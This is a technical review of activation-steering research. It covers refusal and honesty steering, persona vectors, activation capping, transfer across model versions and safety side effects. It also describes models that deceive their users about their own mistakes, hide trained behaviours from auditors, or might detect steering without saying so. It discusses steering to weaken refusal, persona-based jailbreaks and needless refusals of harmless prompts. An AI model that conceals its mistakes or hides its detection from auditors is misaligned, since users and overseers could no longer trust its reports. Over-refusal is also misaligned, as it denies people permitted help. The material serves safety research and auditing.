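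A capability test can't replace a test of needless refusals, because steering can affect one much more than the other. In Llama, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points but raised refusals of harmless neighbouring prompts by 26 points. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral's MMLU accuracy by 10 points, while needless refusals rose by only 3 points.

The selective methods also make different mistakes. In Llama, the harmless prompts that AlphaSteer refused mostly had the same structure as a harmful one, whereas in Gemma, CAST was triggered more by alarming words. An operator whose users fill in a standard template should therefore test harmless prompts that use that template.

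*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength continuously for each input and layer, and reports a better trade-off between toxicity and performance than CAST or AlphaSteer. That comparison concerns toxic text, so it may not hold for refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds steering towards a constructive alternative, so that the answer doesn't end with the refusal.

Anyone with access to a model's activations can also weaken refusal by steering along the same direction. Refusal steering is therefore a safeguard only where the operator controls the code that runs the model.

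### Honesty

The fullest test of honesty steering is *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026), in which Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. Each scenario gave the model a role and a mistake it had made, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asked about the mistake. The system prompt ended with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect.

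They made the vector from 50 scenarios and tested it on 112 others. They trained a linear classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, and used its direction v̂. In Llama, this was nearly the same direction as the difference of means, with an average cosine of 0.94. The classifier also has a boundary m, and counts a token as dishonest if its activation's projection q = v̂·h is below m.

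The experiment compared uniform steering with two selective methods:

| Method | Which tokens it changes | Steered activation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | all | h + αΔv̂ |
| To a target | those with q < m | h + (t − q)v̂ |
| Mirrored | those with q < m | h + 2α(m − q)v̂ |

Here Δ is the gap between the average projections of honest and dishonest answers. The target t lies α standard deviations above the honest average. When α = 1, the mirrored method reflects a token across the boundary, so a token just below the boundary barely moves.

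Suppose the honest average is 20 with a standard deviation of 1, the dishonest average is 0, and the boundary is 10. Three tokens would then end up at these projections:

| Projection before steering | Uniform, α = 1 | To a target, α = 6 | Mirrored, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15 | 26 | 25 |
| 8 | 28 | 26 | 12 |
| 15 | 35 | 15 | 15 |

Uniform steering pushes the last token far past the honest average, although the classifier already counted it as honest.

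A language model scored honesty and coherence separately from 0 to 100. The researchers ran the same comparison for compassion, with a system prompt that told the model to be dismissive. These are the results for Llama with steering at every token, including the prompt:

| System prompt and steering | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
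| Bad prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, uniform | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, to a target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirrored | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

All three methods undid most of the effect of the bad prompt. They were about equally coherent on honesty, partly because of how their settings were chosen. Each method used the setting with the best trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the good prompt's coherence, or about 86 points, so a method that damages coherence more ends up with a weaker setting.

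The chosen settings were also strong, so although the selective methods leave many tokens alone, they change the others a lot. The target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. These are standard deviations of whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far outside the normal range.

Steering the prompt mattered a great deal. When the researchers steered only the answer, honesty reached just 38 to 42 with any of the methods. The instruction to deflect is in the prompt, and steering the prompt's tokens probably weakens it before the answer begins.

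Selective steering does better than uniform steering at preserving capabilities and in long conversations. Uniform steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of answer quality, while the mirrored method preserved them best. Steering to a target preserved the scores in Qwen but lowered them in Llama when used for honesty. In Llama, activations on neutral prompts lay near or below the boundary, so the method treated ordinary questions as dishonest. An operator can easily check for this by counting how often the method steers on everyday text.

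In five-turn conversations about a concealed failure, all three methods restored honesty and kept responses coherent. Uniform steering produced the most repetition, and the mirrored method produced about as much as the honest unsteered model. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, coherence also declined under uniform steering.

Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty vector on tasks unlike the ones it came from. On MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, it raised Llama's score from 54% to 81% with a target and to 76% with mirroring. They also tested it in a version of the game Among Us, where two impostors win by lying to their crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' share of wins from 49% to 95% with a target and to 80% with mirroring. Both improvements also appeared in Qwen.

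This is good evidence that a single direction can affect honesty in quite different situations. But the good system prompt scored 93, well above any steered model, so honesty steering makes most sense where the operator can't trust the prompt. The tests also give higher scores for disclosure, and they can't show whether a model steered this way would reveal a customer's data or another legitimate secret.

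### Persona

Persona Vectors, a 2025 method by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, automates the usual difference-of-means method and applies it to character traits. For each trait, a language model writes five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and 20 questions. The model under study answers each question ten times under each instruction. A judge removes answers that are incoherent or don't follow their instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of remaining answers.

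*Steer Like the LLM*, by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), reran this code for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted the steering strength until the text was as coherent as with a prompt, and then compared how strongly each method expressed the trait, from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
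| Trained vector at one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector at one layer, strength set per token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors at all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, strength set per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The trained vectors imitate a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt for the trait changes the activations and trained each vector to reproduce that change. They also noticed that a prompt changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, so one version learns a strength for each token:

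h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned. The per-token strength helped a lot when steering was applied at one layer, but made little difference when it was applied at all layers, where both versions matched or beat the prompt in most cases. An ordinary persona vector at a single layer therefore understates what steering can do, though it is much easier to make.

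#### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used a similar recipe for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, always steering at layer 15. The results depended strongly on the kind of behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Trait score with steering | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
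| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering seems able to shift a model's disposition but not to supply knowledge. For example, a Marie Curie vector may change the tone of a response without making the model mention her discoveries. In formatting tests, steering produced double spacing well but was worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

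Average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44 with steering, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. The range of strengths may explain much of this gap. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on differences of means. If these differences are an eighth to a quarter as long as the activation in their model, as they are in other models, a coefficient of 20 gives a relative strength of 2.5 to 5. Normalization then leaves only 20% to 37% of the original content. Consistent with this, coherence fell steadily with strength, and most traits peaked at low to moderate coefficients. They also tested only one model at one layer, so their results can't show that a public figure is unsteerable in other models or at other layers.

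Steering can make a model invent facts before it makes the text less fluent. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries written by 13 models towards a topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level. When the steering vector was scaled to more than twice its natural length, models began to invent facts that suited the target, especially when the target was a sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

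Prompting preserved the quality of the summaries but gave weaker control in small models. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best compromise between quality and control. The combination is a sensible default for tone or persona, since neither method has to produce the whole effect alone.

Steering one trait can also change others. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. The added carelessness may be acceptable in a fictional character but not in an assistant that gives medical advice. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) concludes that persona vectors are better for describing a model's tendencies than for adjusting traits independently.

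#### Keeping the assistant persona

Operators more often want a chatbot to keep its usual persona than to take on a new one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides a direction for this in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B, calculated as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over many role-played characters. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of this direction when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user sought emotional support or pressed them about their own nature.

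The drift matters because models far from the assistant end in one turn tended to answer harmful requests more often in the next. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, and depended on the role. Without steering, jailbreak prompts that used a persona to get round a refusal succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to these prompts, though they usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

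Constant steering would also push activations that are already in the normal range. *The Assistant Axis* therefore proposes activation capping, which sets a floor τ:

h ← h + max(0, τ − v̂·h) v̂

Capping raises any activation below the floor to the floor and leaves the others unchanged. The researchers set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the projections in a large sample of answers, close to the assistant's own average, because this gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping had a useful effect only when applied at several layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. Like edits that aim for a target score, caps don't accumulate over the layers.

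### Prompts on which a vector fails

Steering can raise the average behaviour score while moving many prompts in the wrong direction. If it raises the score by 0.25 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 0.14 on the rest, the average gain is 0.12, about the same as in Raj's experiments. The share of prompts that move in the intended direction is therefore worth reporting next to the average.

Some of this unreliability can be predicted from the examples used to make the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested contrastive activation addition on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction. Braun attributes unreliable steering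 to some behaviours not corresponding to a single direction, so that no constant vector can represent them well.

Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and steering success over 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.05), which seems to contradict this. But they measured only the size of the gap between positive and negative examples. A gap of 20 separates two groups well if each has a spread of 5, but poorly if the spread is 50. The gap relative to the spread is a more sensible check, and it takes almost no extra computation once the activations are available.

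Changing the prompts used to make the vector may not help much. Braun compared seven ways of writing them. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Even an exhaustive search for the coefficient may select a value that does nothing on new prompts, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which makes the coefficient depend on the context instead. If the examples of a behaviour are inconsistent, prompting or fine-tuning is probably a better choice than steering.

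### Coefficients and thresholds across tokens

A fixed coefficient turns long activations less than short ones. Per-token scaling corrects this, but selective methods can make steering depend on length again, because they compare the activation's projection with a threshold. The projection is the activation's length times its concept score, so two tokens with a concept score of 0.1 and lengths of 50 and 150 have projections of 5 and 15. A method that steers tokens with projections below 10 would steer only the first, even though the next sublayer receives the same share of the concept from both after normalization.

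Setting the threshold on the concept score, q/‖h‖, avoids this. The change should make little difference for generated tokens in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, because their activation vectors have similar lengths. It should matter more where lengths vary widely.

Equal angles aren't necessarily the best goal, however, since Heyman and Vandeputte's learned strengths improved single-layer steering. Some tokens may also need more steering because of their content, and only a gate or a learned strength can adjust for that.

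Thresholds also depend on the text used to set them. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that caps calibrated on English in Qwen3 32B don't transfer to other languages. If a language's normal projections fall below the English floor, capping changes the activations even when the model is behaving as it should. An operator should plot the projections for each language users write in before choosing a single floor.

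### After a model update

A new version of a model can have different activation lengths and different directions for the same behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured how well vectors survive such changes. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for mathematics at every layer of one model and inserted them into related models. In this table, 1 means the same gain as from the recipient's own vectors, and 0 means no gain:

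| Vectors moved from | To | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Mathematics version | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics version | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruction-tuned | Mathematics version | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Mathematics version | Instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

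Most transfers kept some of the benefit, but few kept most of it, and one made the recipient model worse than using no vectors. Vectors transferred much better from the base model to the instruction-tuned model than in the other direction, probably because instruction tuning mostly adds to what the base model already has, while a vector trained on the tuned model may depend on those additions.

The honesty vector still worked after a different kind of change, fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK score from 56% to 46%. The vector from the original model raised the score to 79% with a target and 75% with mirroring, both above the original 56%. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked where the standard recipe couldn't produce one.

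An old vector is a reasonable starting point after an update, but it should be tested before reuse. Measuring the new activation lengths and making a fresh vector takes only minutes. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, resetting α to the old relative strength may be enough. In any case, thresholds need to be recalculated and the behaviour and capability tests rerun.

### Storing the vector in the weights

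Code that adds a vector at run time can be awkward to maintain, and some software for serving models doesn't support it. In a pre-norm model, one can store the vector in the weights instead. The equations in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* include a bias b₂ that each MLP adds at the end of its computation. With f as the MLP's nonlinear function, the stream after the layer is

h′ = u + W₂ f(W₁N(u) + b₁) + b₂

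Steering between this layer and the next adds αv to h′. Replacing the MLP bias b₂ with b₂ + αv gives the same sum, so every later part of the model receives the same input as with run-time steering, and the outputs are identical apart from rounding. Llama's MLPs have no such bias by default, but one can be added.

With output normalization, the bias is inside another normalization layer:

h′ = u + N_out( W₂ f(W₁N(u) + b₁) + b₂ )

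If you add αv to b₂, N_out rescales it together with the MLP's output, just as it rescales a vector added by a misplaced hook. The amount that reaches the residual stream then varies between tokens, so no choice of α makes this equivalent to adding a constant vector there.

The remedy is to add αv as a bias after the output normalization. If N_out is a LayerNorm, it already has a bias, and adding αv to it reproduces the steering exactly. RMSNorm, which Gemma 2 uses, has no bias, so the model's code needs a new parameter.

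A stored bias can only add a constant vector. Per-token scaling, gates, targets and caps depend on the activation, so they still need code at run time. The bias also applies to every token in the prompt and the response, including the first. It applies to every user too, so an operator can't adjust it or switch it off for a single request.

### Side effects on safety

A steering vector made for a harmless purpose can change how often a model refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited vectors made by contrastive activation addition and found that they reliably changed the success rate of jailbreaks, more so in larger models. The vectors also made models refuse more harmless prompts. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the disturbance but did not fully restore the original level of safety.

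*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It optimizes a vector to remove the part that weakens safety. On average, 105% of the intended effect remained in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 113% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 88% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. So the intended effect doesn't seem to require the damage to safety, at least for these vectors. An operator who finds such damage can try this method before giving up on the vector.

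The side effect can remain after the steering stops. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune a model on data that shows the trait, then remove the vector afterwards. This makes the training less likely to build the trait into the weights. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this in two Qwen models and a Llama model. Within each series of steering strengths, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence didn't fall, but refusal changed.

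With a hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened refusal, so the apparent benefit may come from steering preventing some of that damage.

The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%), but the model answered slightly fewer unsafe prompts on another. In the larger Qwen model, the share of unsafe prompts answered on that second benchmark rose from 42% to 59%, although a third benchmark showed an improvement. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise, but the disagreement between benchmarks is a good reason to use more than one.

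Steering can also cause broad misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that vectors derived from training on one narrow kind of bad example led several models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength, then fell as the text became incoherent. A test at one very high strength could therefore miss the problem, so safety tests should cover the strength users will get and a few strengths above and below it.

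### Steering as a test, and models that detect it

Researchers also use steering to examine models before release. In AuditBench, an AI agent tries to discover a hidden behaviour that a model has learned not to admit. The agent succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases using the selective honesty steering of Herbster and colleagues, compared with about 40% using the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. Damage to fluency matters less here because an auditor needs only one revealing answer and customers don't see the output.

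Such a test is harder to interpret if the model can tell that someone is steering it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports that production Claude models detected injected vectors only unreliably in an earlier experiment by Lindsey (2025). It also shows that training can greatly improve detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector was present and which concept it stood for, then tested them on 121 new concepts.

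Before training, the models detected at most 8% of the injected vectors. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and identified the concept in 71%, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43%. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no vectors below their natural length but more than 90% at twice that length, which is within the range people use for steering.

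The models had learned to recognize a family of directions rather than disturbances in general. Gemma detected vectors made by other methods only when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. It correctly dismissed random vectors of the same length 94% of the time. By the last layer, the changes caused by different concepts had turned towards a shared direction, with an average cosine of about 0.75. The model seems to base its report on that direction.

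Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because the originals often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

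The training had other drawbacks. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%. A developer is unlikely to accept such a model, but a better training method might avoid these drawbacks. Auditors who use steering can check for the problem by asking the model, with and without a vector, whether anything has changed its activations. A denial is weak evidence that the model hasn't detected the vector, since it might do so without saying so.
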